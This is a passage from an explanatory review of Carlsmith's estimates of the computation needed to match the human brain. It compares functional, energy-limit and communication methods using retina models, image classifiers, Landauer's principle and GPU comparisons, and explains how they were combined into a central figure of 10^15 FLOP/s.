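| Mass or volume | 4 × 10^3 to 10^5 | 4 × 10^12 to 10^14 |
| Neurons | 10^3 to 10^4 | 10^12 to 10^13 |
| Synapses | 10^5 to 10^6 | 10^14 to 10^15 |
| Energy use | 4 × 10^3 | 4 × 10^12 |

The range for mass is wide because the sources disagree about how heavy a retina is. Moravec used 0.02 grams, while Rahul Sarpeshkar calculated 0.4 grams from its area and thickness. Replacing only Moravec's weight with Sarpeshkar's would lower Moravec's total for the brain from 10^14 to 4 × 10^12.

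The choice between scaling by neurons and scaling by synapses matters more. Sarpeshkar lists about 10^9 synapses in the retina, which has about 10^8 neurons, so a retinal neuron has about 10 synapses on average. A typical neuron in the brain has 1,000 to 10,000. If most of the computation happens at synapses, as the mechanistic method assumes, a retinal neuron computes far less than an average neuron, and it is better to scale by synapses. Doing so also gives the highest totals. However, Carlsmith didn't know where Sarpeshkar had found his synapse count.

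### Networks that predict retinal cells

Since Moravec's estimate, researchers have trained artificial networks to predict when ganglion cells fire. Carlsmith used two that worked comparatively well on natural images, for which firing is harder to predict than for spots or moving bars.

Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) trained a convolutional network with three layers on recordings from salamander retinas. The correlation between its predictions and the cells' responses was above 0.7, close to the limit of about 0.8 that the cells' own reliability sets. Predicting one second of one cell's firing takes about 2 × 10^10 FLOP. Most of this goes on processing the image, and many cells can share that work, so the total for a retina with a million ganglion cells depends on how many cells share one network:

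- 10 cells, as in a typical experiment: 2 × 10^9 FLOP/s per cell, or 2 × 10^15 for the retina
- 676 cells, the size of the network's last layer: 3 × 10^7 per cell, or 3 × 10^13 for the retina
- 2,500 cells, the number of pixels in the input: about 10^7 per cell, or 10^13 for the retina

Carlsmith used the last figure, but said he had no clear grip on how to choose the number of cells.

Batty and colleagues (2017) used recordings from primates and a recurrent network, which carries information forward from one step to the next. It captured about 80% of the variance that a model could hope to explain. Its input is a patch of 31 × 31 pixels, and it has two layers of 50 units that also receive their own layer's previous output. Each step therefore takes:

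(961 + 50) × 50 + (50 + 50) × 50 = 55,550 multiplications

The network needs roughly 10^8 FLOP/s, counting one addition for each multiplication and about 1,200 steps a second. Carlsmith assumed that the network modeled only one cell, which gives 10^14 FLOP/s for the retina.

The two totals, 10^13 and 10^14 FLOP/s, are less consistent than they look, because Carlsmith assumed that 2,500 cells could share one convolutional network but that each cell needed its own recurrent network. If each cell also needed its own convolutional network, the convolutional total for the retina would be 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s, 200 times the recurrent total. If 100 cells could share a recurrent network, the recurrent total would fall to about 10^12 FLOP/s.

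Multiplying Carlsmith's totals by 10^3 to 10^6 gives whole-brain estimates of 10^16 to 10^19 FLOP/s from the convolutional network and 10^17 to 10^20 FLOP/s from the recurrent one. Both ranges lie mostly above the mechanistic method's range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

#### Why the networks may be too large

Carlsmith thought these networks might use far more computation than the retina's job requires. The convolutional network needs 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s to process images of 50 × 50 pixels. A program can name the main object in ten colour images of 224 × 224 pixels every second with half as much computation, and it presumably has to detect edges to do so.

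The network needs so much computation partly because of its design. *Modeling Retinal Ganglion Cells with Neural Differential Equations* (Dobek, Jankowski and Krawiec, 2025) describes it as taking in 40 consecutive frames at once and making a new prediction every 10 milliseconds. Each frame therefore passes through the first layer 40 times, although the monitor in the experiment refreshed only 30 times a second. The seven-layer network that imitated a cortical neuron had the same inefficiency, which a later model with a memory avoided.

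Dobek and colleagues tried models with a memory on the same salamander recordings. These had a fifth to an eighth as many parameters as the convolutional network and a lower average error, but they were worse at timing the peaks in firing. Where the correlations were closest, a model with 54,000 parameters reached 0.569, against 0.586 for a convolutional network with 281,000. The result suggests that the original network is larger than it needs to be, but there is no new total because they did not count FLOP. Their models also still processed 40 frames for every prediction.

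A model of the retina can probably be simplified only so far. According to *Retinal processing of natural scenes* (2025), two layers often suffice for flashed still images, while moving natural scenes seem to require at least three. Sarpeshkar estimated about 10^10 FLOP/s for the retina, allowing one multiplication per synapse 12 times a second. This falls between Moravec's estimate and those based on the networks. Carlsmith found little justification for the estimate in Sarpeshkar's text.

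#### What the networks leave out

The networks may also use less computation than a full replacement for the retina would need, because they don't do everything a retina does. Their developers trained them on a narrow range of small black-and-white images. They don't adapt to changes in light, although the neuroscientist Markus Meister told Carlsmith that a model with three variables can capture that adaptation. They also predict each cell's response separately, while a full replacement would probably have to reproduce correlations between cells.

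Nobody knows how many omissions there are. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor E.J. Chichilnisky* (2020), Chichilnisky says that humans have about 20 types of ganglion cell, which all do very different things. Chichilnisky's laboratory had recorded about 50 billion spikes from roughly 500,000 cells, but even these recordings may not be enough, because showing a retina every possible stimulus would take lifetimes.

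Moravec's figure and those from the networks differ by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000 for the same piece of tissue. Moravec's figure is for a program that finds edges and movement, whereas the networks have to reproduce the firing of particular cells. Carlsmith's question is closer to Moravec's, since a robot could see without reproducing the spikes of a salamander's retinal cells. But Moravec's program does only part of the retina's work, and nobody has built one that does all of it.

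### Whether the retina is typical

Even a perfect estimate for the retina would be a poor guide to the brain if the rest of the brain worked differently. The retina is highly specialised, because it has to fit inside the eye and let light through. Signals pass through it mostly in one direction, while the cortex has many loops. The retina also probably changes less with experience, though Chichilnisky thought this was a difference of degree. Dobek and colleagues found little sign that the salamander cells' responses depended on anything but the recent past, whereas the brain's responses must also depend on longer-term memories.

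Most of these differences suggest that the brain needs more computation per neuron than the retina does, but some retina experts were fairly sympathetic to scaling up. Meister did not think the retina was particularly simplistic compared with other circuits, and said it probably has a hundred types of cell. Moravec argued that vision is so important to survival that evolution may have packed more computation into the retina than into average neural tissue, in which case scaling up from the retina would overestimate the computation the brain needs.

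Carlsmith rightly found the retina's low plasticity especially important, because a region that learns little can't reduce the mechanistic method's uncertainty about learning. He took the network-based totals as weak evidence that the brain needs more than 10^17 FLOP/s.

### Image classifiers and the visual cortex

EfficientNet-B2, an image classifier that assigns each picture to one of a fixed set of categories, performs about 10^9 FLOP per picture. On ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories, its five best guesses include the right answer about 95% of the time. One person who took such a test scored 94.9%. People can recognise about ten images a second, so EfficientNet-B2 would need about 10^10 FLOP/s to keep up with them.

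The region that corresponds to this program is harder to define. The primary visual cortex (V1), which handles an early stage of vision, has roughly 0.3 to 3% of the brain's neurons, and the visual cortex as a whole has perhaps 1 to 10%. Both do much more than classify pictures. Carlsmith therefore had to guess how much of their capacity goes to tasks like classification, and by what factor the classifier would have to grow to match people fully:

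brain FLOP/s = 10^10 × growth factor ÷ share of the brain used for classification

| Estimate | Capacity used for classification | Share of the whole brain | Growth factor | Brain FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% of the visual cortex | 0.1 to 1% | 10 | 10^13 to 10^14 |
| Middle | 1% of the visual cortex | 0.01 to 0.1% | 100 | 10^15 to 10^16 |
| High | 1% of V1 | 0.003 to 0.03% | 1,000 | 3 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |

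These totals fit the mechanistic range well, but Carlsmith described both guesses as "very made-up". The growth factor of 10 roughly covers the difference between the 150,000 numbers in a typical input image and the million ganglion cells that send signals to the brain. A factor of 100 is about the extra computation needed to run BiT-L, a larger classifier that performs better on unfamiliar photographs. Carlsmith said he chose the remaining factor of 10 arbitrarily.

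#### The match with neural activity

The case for comparing classifiers with the visual cortex rests on similarities in how they process images, as well as on accuracy. Units in a classifier's early layers respond to lines and edges at particular angles, as many V1 neurons do. Cadena and colleagues (2019) used a network trained to classify images to predict the activity of V1 neurons in monkeys, and explained 51.6% of the variance that the images could account for. Yamins and colleagues (2014) found similar results for two later stages of vision. Researchers have also used such networks to design images that make neurons at one of those stages fire more than natural images do.

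Those percentages leave out activity that has nothing to do with the image. Cadena and colleagues recorded from 307 neurons, and the image accounted for more than 15% of the variance in only about half of them. In that half, it accounted for about 28% on average. The network therefore explains about:

0.5 × 0.28 × 0.5 = 7% of the variance in V1's activity

Carlsmith thought a number like this might help to estimate the share of capacity used for classification, but didn't explore it much. Assuming classification uses 7% of V1's capacity instead of 1% would divide the high estimate by seven. However, explained variance doesn't measure computation. Konrad Kording pointed out that a trivial fact about a computer can account for half of the variance in the activity of its transistors.

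Later work strengthens his objection. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, trained over 600 vision networks, including versions of EfficientNet-B2. They compared the networks with recordings from four visual areas in primates, and with the mistakes primates make when recognising objects. More training compute kept improving the match with the mistakes, but the match with neural activity levelled off at about 0.48, where 1 is the best possible score. Some types of untrained network matched the neural activity well even though they couldn't yet classify anything, so a match with neural activity is poor evidence that a network can do what the neurons do.

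The same study offers some help with the growth factor. Gokce and Schrimpf fitted a curve to the match with primates' mistakes:

match = 1 − 1.4 × C^−0.06, where C is the training compute in units of 10^13 FLOP

On this curve, halving the remaining mismatch takes about 100,000 times as much training compute. Gokce and Schrimpf also estimated that the best model size grows as training compute to the power of 0.3, so the network would have about 30 times as many parameters. If FLOP grew in proportion to parameters, the increase would be within Carlsmith's range of 10 to 1,000 times, but it would close only half of the gap. But a program doesn't need to make a primate's mistakes to see as well as one, so the curve may overstate what the brain's tasks require.

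### Equal scores on different jobs

A classifier can score 95% on ImageNet without matching human vision. People can recognise far more than ImageNet's 1,000 kinds of object, and they can pick out a particular mug or one of the roughly 5,000 faces that an average person knows. They also cope better with variation in images. When Barbu and colleagues (2019) tested recognition programs on ObjectNet, a set of more varied photographs, the programs' performance fell by 40 to 45%. Geirhos and colleagues (2018) compared networks with people who saw each image for a fifth of a second. The networks were more accurate on the kinds of image they had trained on, but people generally did better once the images had been altered.

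Classification is also a small part of vision. V1 neurons in mice respond to the animal's own movements and to where it thinks it is in a maze, and human V1 fills in missing parts of a moving pattern. Kate Storrs, one of the experts Carlsmith consulted, said that naming the main object in a picture is a tiny portion of what the visual system can do, and that the system also has to make sense of a three-dimensional space full of objects.

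Choosing a somewhat more demanding task can raise the estimate substantially. EfficientDet-D7, a program that locates several objects in one image, uses 3 × 10^11 FLOP per image, 300 times as much as EfficientNet-B2. Using it in the middle row of the table would give a total of 3 × 10^17 to 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s. This total probably counts some of the difficulty twice, because the growth factor of 100 was meant to correct for the use of a simpler program.

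The method can also underestimate the brain's computing power. Suppose a person uses 1% of the brain to multiply two large numbers mentally and takes 100 seconds. A computer needs one FLOP for the same task, which over 100 seconds is 0.01 FLOP/s. Dividing by 1% gives the whole brain a computing power of 1 FLOP/s. The brain evolved to find food and avoid predators and is very inefficient at arithmetic. Carlsmith considered visual recognition a fairer test for this reason, but nobody has a measure of how close the brain comes to its best at any given task.

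His biggest doubt was whether the share of capacity means anything. He compared estimating it to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. Even "at least a millionth" isn't clearly a sensible answer, because a wheelbarrow doesn't do a definite part of what legs do. Using evidence from whole AI systems avoids dividing up the brain, but it still requires a judgment about which human tasks those systems match.

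Carlsmith gave the estimates from the visual cortex less weight than the mechanistic ones, but he thought they weakly suggested that the mechanistic range was not much too low. For the whole-brain total to rise well above 10^17 FLOP/s, fully modeling just 1% of V1 would have to take about 1,000 times as much computation as running a classifier that names ten objects a second.

### Drexler's comparisons

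K. Eric Drexler applied the same reasoning to speech and language, and Ray Kurzweil had earlier applied it to hearing. Carlsmith lists three of their comparisons without having checked them:

| Source | Task and program | Program's FLOP/s | Assumed share of the brain | Brain total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler (2019) | Transcribing speech, Deep Speech 2 | 10^9 | More than 0.1% | 10^12 |
| Drexler (2019) | Translating a sentence a second, Google's translation system | 10^11 | 1% | 10^13 |
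| Kurzweil (2005) | Locating sounds, work by Lloyd Watts | 10^11 | 0.1% | 10^14 |

Drexler's limit of 10^15 FLOP/s, which AI Impacts quotes, leaves a wide margin for error in the share of the brain's capacity that each task is assumed to use. On this reasoning, the brain would need more than 10^15 FLOP/s only if transcribing speech used less than 0.0001% of its capacity and translation less than 0.01%. Shares that small are hard to believe if the speech and translation programs do the same work as people.

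That condition is the weak point. A person who translates a sentence usually understands it and could answer questions about it, explain a joke in it or notice that it is false. A translation program of that period could match a person's output on many sentences without any of these abilities. If most of the translator's brain activity goes into understanding, the program replaces only a small part of the 1% that Drexler allowed, and the estimate for the whole brain rises accordingly. Drexler's figures are most convincing for narrow tasks that need little understanding, but those tasks are the least useful for estimating the computing power needed to match the rest of the brain.

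## Checking the figure against the brain's energy use and communication

Drexler had to guess how much of the brain people use to translate, and Carlsmith had to guess which details of a synapse matter. The limit method, which starts from the brain's energy use, and the communication method, which starts from communication within the brain, need fewer such guesses.

Some physical limits on computation are too high to be useful. In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that a one-kilogram laptop could perform at most 5 × 10^50 operations a second. Carlsmith used a much lower limit, which applies to any computer that erases information.

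### The energy needed to erase a bit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least this much energy into the surroundings:

k × T × ln 2

Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature in kelvin. The argument relies on entropy, which is *k* times the natural logarithm of the number of states a system could be in. A memory cell that holds either 0 or 1 has two possible states. Erasing it means setting it to 0 whatever it held before, which leaves one possible state and lowers its entropy by *k* ln 2. Total entropy can't fall, so the entropy of something else must rise by at least as much. A computer's own parts can absorb a little entropy, but if the computer keeps running, it must eventually release entropy into its surroundings. Adding a unit of entropy to surroundings at temperature *T* takes *T* units of energy.

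The brain uses about 20 watts and has a temperature of about 310 kelvin, so:

- Energy per bit: 1.38 × 10^-23 × 310 × 0.693 = 3 × 10^-21 joules
- Bits per second: 20 ÷ (3 × 10^-21) = 7 × 10^21

In *Energetics of the brain and AI*, Sandberg (2016) calculated a limit of 1.6 × 10^22 from the same 20 watts, using a minimum energy per bit of 1.3 × 10^-21 joules. He probably used a base-10 logarithm in the formula by mistake, since that gives his value and the natural logarithm does not. The difference raises his limit by a factor of 2.3.

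The inputs are also fairly secure. Most estimates of the brain's power use lie between 10 and 20 watts, and perhaps 40% of it goes to upkeep, such as making proteins and fats. Even at 10 watts with 40% subtracted, the limit would be 2 × 10^21 bits a second. Cold air around the head doesn't change the limit. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel, Spring 2020* (2020), the physicist Jess Riedel explains that the brain has to release its entropy through the blood and skull, so the limit depends on their temperature.

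The physicist David Wolpert was more cautious about applying Landauer's formula to the brain. The formula covers a simple case with two equally likely states and surroundings at a single temperature. The brain constantly takes in new information, performs many computations at once and exchanges heat with more than one part of its surroundings. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert, January 24, 2020* (2020), he thought a rigorous calculation would take a large research project, but he still accepted the simple one as a first rough limit on how many bits the brain could be erasing.

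### From erased bits to FLOP/s

A limit on erased bits becomes a limit on FLOP/s only if each FLOP stands for at least one erased bit. For an ordinary computer this is easy to show. Adding or multiplying two 8-bit numbers turns 16 bits into 8, so unless the computer saves an input it loses at least 8 bits. Real circuits also erase bits in the intermediate steps. Hänninen and colleagues estimated in 2011 that the most efficient of the digital multiplier designs they compared erases 8*n*² bits to multiply two *n*-bit numbers, or 512 bits for 8-bit numbers. On 20 watts at body temperature, the highest possible totals are:

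- 1 bit per FLOP: 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s
- 8 bits per FLOP: 9 × 10^20 FLOP/s
- 512 bits per FLOP: 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s

The 10^21 in Carlsmith's headline answer comes from the middle figure. He gave little weight to the lowest figure because analog circuits, which compute with continuous quantities such as electric current, may be far more efficient than digital ones. Rahul Sarpeshkar estimated that an 8-bit multiplication takes about 3,000 transistors in a digital circuit but only 4 to 8 in an analog one.

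These totals are limits on an ideal computer that performs standard FLOPs, but the brain may work in some other way. Carlsmith explained the problem by extending his bridge analogy. In his example, every brick needs a pound of mortar, and the builders of the old bridge used at most 100,000 pounds. If they built it of brick, 100,000 bricks are enough for a new one. But if the old bridge is steel, one can infer very little from the amount of mortar, because steel may need hardly any.

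To get from bits to FLOP/s for the brain, the argument needs two further claims:

- On average, the smallest useful operation in the brain erases at least one bit.
- On average, one FLOP is enough to do the work of such an operation.

Riedel and the physicist Jared Kaplan expected something like both to be true. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Jared Kaplan, January 23, 2020* (2020), Kaplan held that computing systems generally erase about one bit per operation and don't do many complicated things with a bit before erasing it. Riedel noted that the software people write has many steps that destroy information. He also gave the example of a rock flying towards someone's head. Trillions of photons carry information about the rock to the eye, and the brain has to reduce it to a decision to dodge left or right, discarding nearly everything else.

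The rock example shows that the brain discards a lot of information, but not that it discards a bit at every step. A brain could in theory discard trillions of bits, a tiny fraction of 7 × 10^21, and also do an enormous amount of other computing that erased nothing.

### Computing without erasing

Computer scientists know how such computing would work in principle. An operation is logically reversible if you can work out its input from its output. Adding 5 and 3 to get 8 is not reversible, because 8 could also be 6 plus 2. If the computer keeps the 5 alongside the 8, it can recover the 3, so it has erased no information.

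Storing the intermediate results of every step would soon fill the memory. The computer can avoid this by running the calculation forwards, copying the answer, and then running every step backwards to undo the intermediate results. Riedel cited a 1989 algorithm by the physicist Charles Bennett that makes a large computation reversible while slowing it down by a factor of only two or three. Any computation can be made reversible in this way, so Landauer's principle alone puts no limit on how many FLOP/s a 20-watt machine could replace.

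Wolpert disagreed, arguing that reusing a reversible computer requires erasing everything it has stored, including the old input, which uses up all the energy saved. Riedel replied that in most interesting computations the intermediate results take up far more memory than the input and output, often exponentially more, so erasing only the input and output uses little energy by comparison.

Riedel's reply seems right for the brain. Sarpeshkar treats the retina as receiving 36 billion bits a second. At Landauer's minimum, erasing all of them would take:

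3.6 × 10^10 × 3 × 10^-21 = about 10^-10 watts

That is a ten-billionth of a watt out of the brain's 20. Even if the brain must erase everything it sees, this barely limits how much it computes in between.

Paul Christiano didn't think that energy use and bit erasure alone could give an upper bound either. He saw no reason to treat operations that erase bits as the natural unit of computing. If proteins could carry out a large matrix multiplication directly, the matrix would have to be reversible, but reversible matrices are just as useful for deep learning as any others. Multiplying 1,000 inputs by a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix takes an ordinary computer a million multiplications and about as many additions, so such a protein machine would do the work of about two million FLOP without erasing any bits. Kaplan did not find such matrices a helpful example of what the brain could be doing. Christiano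 didn't believe in the protein machine himself, but thought it had to be ruled out on grounds other than energy and bit erasure.

Particular theories of the brain are easier to test. Beniaguev and colleagues trained a seven-layer network to imitate one neuron, and using it for every neuron in the brain would take 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s. At 8 erased bits per FLOP, this would erase 1.6 × 10^22 bits a second, more than twice what 20 watts allows. The brain therefore can't be carrying out that network's arithmetic in the ordinary irreversible way. Likewise, a neuron's membrane potential resets after each spike, so if it holds information that matters to a task, the reset probably erases some of it.

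### The brain's wasteful machinery

Reversible computing saves a meaningful share of energy only on hardware that wastes very little. Riedel noted that saving the 0.69 *kT* needed to erase a bit makes almost no difference to a machine that loses thousands of *kT* per operation anyway. The better argument for the bound is therefore based on what the brain is made of. It requires only that each useful operation uses at least 0.69 *kT* of energy, whether or not the operation erases anything.

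Engineers are very far from building a computer that uses less energy than Landauer's minimum. A V100 runs at 300 watts and performs 10^14 FLOP/s, so each FLOP takes 3 × 10^-12 joules, a billion times that minimum. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank, January 22, 2020* (2020) introduces Frank as an expert on reversible computing, which combines reversible algorithms with extremely efficient hardware. He said the biggest obstacle is that operations which waste less energy also run more slowly. Another obstacle, according to Christiano, is that a reversible computer can't spend energy to force its parts into a known state before each step, as an ordinary computer can, so its calculation has to work with whatever state every relevant part is in.

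The brain's signaling appears to use far more energy than Landauer's minimum. Peter Lennie estimates that a spike uses 2.4 × 10^9 molecules of ATP, or about 6 × 10^10 *kT*, since each molecule releases about 25 *kT*. A spike reaches 1,000 to 10,000 synapses, so it uses 6 × 10^6 to 6 × 10^7 *kT* per synapse. Even if each spike arriving at a synapse does the work of 100 FLOP, the top of Carlsmith's range, the brain uses roughly 100,000 to a million times Landauer's minimum per FLOP.

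That calculation includes only the computing that the mechanistic method already counts. Someone who believes in hidden computation inside cells could say that this computation happens elsewhere and more efficiently. Kaplan replied that the brain's general properties are unsuited to such efficient computation. The brain is warm and its parts are large. It makes its signals strong enough to stand out from noise, which wastes heat, and it relies on chemicals that spread by diffusion, which always increases entropy. He also pointed out that neurons are similar across species. If each one did a great deal of computing internally, the neurons of animals that have very few would do so too, which he found implausible.

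If any hidden machinery in the brain runs on ATP, the brain's ATP use sets a tighter limit. The brain uses at most about 2 × 10^20 ATP molecules a second. According to Open Philanthropy's notes, Christiano was willing to bet that it needs at least ten of them to do the work of one FLOP, which would put the total below 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s.

The protein-building that Kempes and colleagues studied comes much closer to the minimum. Wolpert, who worked on that calculation, expected neurons to be much less efficient, but said he didn't know. Frank thought some processes in the brain might be nearly reversible and play a part in computation.

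The claim that one FLOP can replace one operation is less certain than the claim about energy. Wolpert and Rosa Cao both warned that some of what the brain does through its chemistry may be hard to simulate in silicon. Riedel accepted the bound only if a digital computer can simulate the brain's computing with modest overhead, though he would have found it fairly shocking if it couldn't.

#### How much the bound is worth

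Carlsmith thought it very unlikely that matching the brain takes more than 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s, and he expected 10^21 and even 10^20 to be more than enough. This helped justify the upper half of his headline answer. He relied heavily on the experts' confidence, and acknowledged that the hardware arguments he found most persuasive barely depend on Landauer's principle. Without the step about erased bits, there is no particular reason to base the limit on 0.69 *kT*.

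The same method gives a very high answer for the V100, a chip whose capacity is known. At room temperature, its 300 watts of power is enough to erase about 10^23 bits a second, so at one bit per FLOP the bound is 10^23 FLOP/s, a billion times the chip's actual capacity. Kaplan said that using the bound to estimate the brain's computing was like using the world's population to estimate the number of fraudulent votes in an American presidential election.

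He did think the bound was a good answer to people who say the brain could be doing almost any amount of computing. For example, Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate of 10^25 FLOP/s for simulating the chemistry of brain cells is over 1,000 times the number of bits the brain can erase per second. But the bound doesn't help choose between 10^14 and 10^17 FLOP/s, because both are at least tens of thousands of times lower.

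### Is the brain close to the limit?

Writers on the forum LessWrong later argued over how close the brain comes to these physical limits. The debate began with *Brain Efficiency*, a long essay by Jacob Cannell. A comment under the post *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* sets out the central ideas. Computers are made of smaller computing elements, which can be no smaller than a few nanometres. At that scale, Landauer's energy is about as large as the random jolts of energy from heat, so an element needs several times as much energy to work quickly and reliably.

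The chance that heat flips a bit held in place by an energy barrier *E* is about e^(−E/kT) at each attempt. At Landauer's minimum of 0.69 *kT*, the chance is one half, which is too high for the bit to be useful. Cutting it to one in 10^15 takes about 35 *kT*, or 50 times the minimum. By this rough calculation, if the brain's bits had to be that reliable, its 20 watts would be enough for about 1.4 × 10^20 of them a second instead of 7 × 10^21.

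*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* is a reply that calls Cannell's thermodynamic analysis flawed, and the arithmetic supports that criticism. Even at the top of Carlsmith's range, with 10^15 spikes reaching synapses every second, 20 watts allows 2 × 10^-14 joules per spike. That is enough to erase about 7 million bits at Landauer's minimum. A digital circuit multiplying two 8-bit numbers has to erase 512 bits. At 50 times the minimum energy per bit, it would use as much energy as erasing 25,600 bits at the minimum. The brain uses over 200 times more than that on one spike at one synapse. Some of the difference goes to carrying signals over a distance, which this comparison leaves out.

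Both positions imply a figure below the bound. If reliable computing needs many times Landauer's minimum, as Cannell argued, the brain has enough energy for fewer than 7 × 10^21 operations. If the brain is instead far from the limit, it performs fewer operations than its energy would allow.

Cannell's own hardware figures were low. In the discussion under his essay, he estimated that about 1,000 graphics processors, each drawing about a kilowatt, could run 1,000 copies of a brain-sized network if people knew the brain's remaining secrets. Each copy would use about 100 times as much energy as the brain. The estimate depends on all the copies sharing a single network, because one processor would not have enough memory for a brain-sized network of its own.

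Sandberg doubted that the brain's energy use has much bearing on AI. A program written from scratch might work with high-level concepts without imitating billions of firing neurons, so its energy needs could be unrelated to the brain's.

### How much information moves around

A computer needs to move numbers as well as calculate with them, and engineers try to keep the two in balance. If evolution produced a similar balance, the amount of communication within the brain would be a clue to how much the brain computes. Carlsmith discussed two versions of this argument.

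AI Impacts used a measure called traversed edges per second (TEPS), which comes from a speed test for supercomputers. The test measures how fast a machine can search a large random network of points by following the lines, or edges, that join them. AI Impacts treated neurons as the points and synapses as the edges, so a spike crossing a synapse counts as one traversed edge. The group estimated that the brain traverses between 0.18 × 10^14 and 6.4 × 10^14 edges a second.

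It then looked at eight supercomputers, which on average managed 1.7 billion traversed edges for every trillion FLOP, or one edge for about 590 FLOP. Applied to the brain, this ratio gives:

- Low: 0.18 × 10^14 × 590 = 1.1 × 10^16 FLOP/s
- High: 6.4 × 10^14 × 590 = 3.8 × 10^17 FLOP/s

AI Impacts' published range is slightly lower, at 0.9 × 10^16 to 3.4 × 10^17, because its calculation uses the median ratio of 1.9 billion.

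This check is less independent than it seems, because the number of crossings is the same count of spikes through synapses that the mechanistic method uses. The calculation is therefore that method with 590 FLOP per spike instead of 1 to 100. The only new input is the 590, a ratio taken from eight supercomputers, and the ratio depends on the kind of computer being built. Christiano noted that the traditional processors in ordinary computers do less arithmetic per unit of communication than the graphics processors that now run AI, and that applying the traditional processors' ratio to the brain would give a very low estimate. AI Impacts had not investigated whether brains and supercomputers have similar ratios.

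#### Christiano's comparison with a graphics processor

Christiano estimated the brain's internal communication in bytes per second. If a neuron fires about once a second and the timing of each spike is accurate to a millisecond, the spike has 1,000 possible times, so it carries log2(1,000), or about 10 bits. Timing accurate to a microsecond would only double this. For 10^11 neurons, the total is 10^12 bits per second, or roughly 10^11 bytes per second, most of it over short distances. About 10^8 axons cross between the brain's two halves, carrying about 10^8 bytes per second in total. Christiano allowed 10^9 bytes per second for all long-distance communication.

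A V100 moves 10^12 bytes a second to and from its memory and 3 × 10^11 to and from other chips, which are respectively 10 and 300 times the brain's rates. Christiano argued that if two computers are comparable in one respect and nothing else is known, the best guess is that they are comparable in other respects too. By that reasoning, the brain's computing would be no more than a V100's 10^14 FLOP/s.

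Christiano's estimate is at least 100 times lower than AI Impacts' estimate from traversed edges, mostly because he counted a spike's 10 bits once, when the neuron sends it, while AI Impacts counted the spike again at each of the thousands of synapses it reaches.

Much more is known about other features of the brain and the V100 than about their communication, and the other comparisons give different results. The last column below is based on the assumption that computing power is proportional to the resource being compared.

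| Resource | V100 | Brain | Implied FLOP/s for the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-distance communication | 3 × 10^11 bytes/s | 10^9 bytes/s | 3 × 10^11 |
| Power | 300 W | 20 W | 7 × 10^12 |
| Short-distance communication | 10^12 bytes/s | 10^11 bytes/s | 10^13 |
| Memory, at one byte per synapse | 3 × 10^10 bytes | 10^14 to 10^15 bytes | 3 × 10^17 to 3 × 10^18 |

Estimates of how many V100s would match the brain differ by a factor of up to ten million, depending on which resource is compared. Storing the brain's synapses would take about 3,000 to 30,000 V100s, which makes the brain comparable to a large computing cluster on that measure. Because the argument gives no reason to prefer one resource over another, it supports almost any figure in Carlsmith's mechanistic range and many outside it.

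In Christiano's more careful version, extra computing helps less and less if communication stays fixed, and vice versa. He thought an even split between two such complementary resources is usually reasonable, because halving the share of one frees only enough to increase the other by half. A brain with the equivalent of 10^20 FLOP/s and the modest traffic in the table would be badly designed, since evolution could have improved it by moving energy and space from computing to communication. He added that a machine with more communication than the brain might match its overall performance with less computing.

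Applying this to the brain would require separating its computing from its communication. By one estimate, spikes use 16% of the cortex's energy and processes at synapses use 44%, but a synapse both passes a signal on and changes its effect. Christiano himself said that the distinction blurs over very short distances. The best split also varies with the task, and the constraints on evolution differed from those on a chip designer.

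Carlsmith had not explored these questions much or checked the figures, so he put little weight on the method and included it mainly to encourage others to work on it. Christiano thought estimates of the brain's communication might be more reliable than estimates of its computing. Communication estimates would also be useful without conversion to FLOP/s, because a computer that simulates the brain has to move that much information however fast it does arithmetic.

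## Combining the four methods into one central figure

The four methods give figures from 10^12 to 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s, a spread of almost ten orders of magnitude. Carlsmith combined them by judgement. He described in words how far he trusted each estimate but assigned no numerical weights, so nobody can recompute his central figure of 10^15 FLOP/s from the methods.

### The estimates side by side

| Method | FLOP/s | Weight in the review |
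|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic, without modelling every neuron and synapse | Below 10^13 | Plausibly enough |
| Mechanistic, simple models | 10^13 to 10^15 | Plausible, and the usual approach in the literature |
| Mechanistic, with more for learning and dendrites | 10^15 to 10^17 | Plausible |
| Mechanistic, very detailed models | Above 10^17 | Possible, but with little positive evidence |
| Functional, Moravec's retina | 10^12 to 10^15 | Incomplete, but perhaps a useful ballpark |
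| Functional, networks that predict retinal cells | 10^16 to 10^20 | Weak evidence for more than 10^17 |
| Functional, visual cortex | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 | Weak evidence that 10^13 to 10^17 isn't much too low |
| Limit, from erased bits | 10^19 to 7 × 10^21 | A need for more than 10^21 is very unlikely, though the bound isn't strict |
| Limit, one ATP molecule per FLOP | 10^20 | Probably more than enough |
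| Communication, comparison with a V100 | At most 10^14 | Little, because he hadn't checked it |
| Communication, traversed edges | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 | Little, for the same reason |

On a logarithmic scale, 10^15 is the midpoint of the main mechanistic range, which runs from 10^13 to 10^17. Carlsmith gave no formula for choosing this figure. He found the mechanistic range plausible and thought the reasons for a lower total were stronger than the reasons for a higher one, which supports the claim that a budget in the middle of the range is enough.

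An average would have come out differently. Suppose someone takes the logarithmic midpoint of each range, averages the versions within each method, and leaves out the ATP figure and the two open-ended mechanistic rows:

- Mechanistic: 10^15
- Functional: 4 × 10^15
- Communication: 2 × 10^15
- Limit: 3 × 10^20

The average of all four methods is about 4 × 10^16, or 40 times Carlsmith's figure. The limit method raises the average because its numbers are upper bounds, which averaging treats as estimates. The other three methods average 2 × 10^15, but they agree less than they seem to, because the functional figure is partly an average of 3 × 10^13 from Moravec's retina estimate and 10^18 from the networks that predict the responses of retinal cells.

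### Three statements that readers run together

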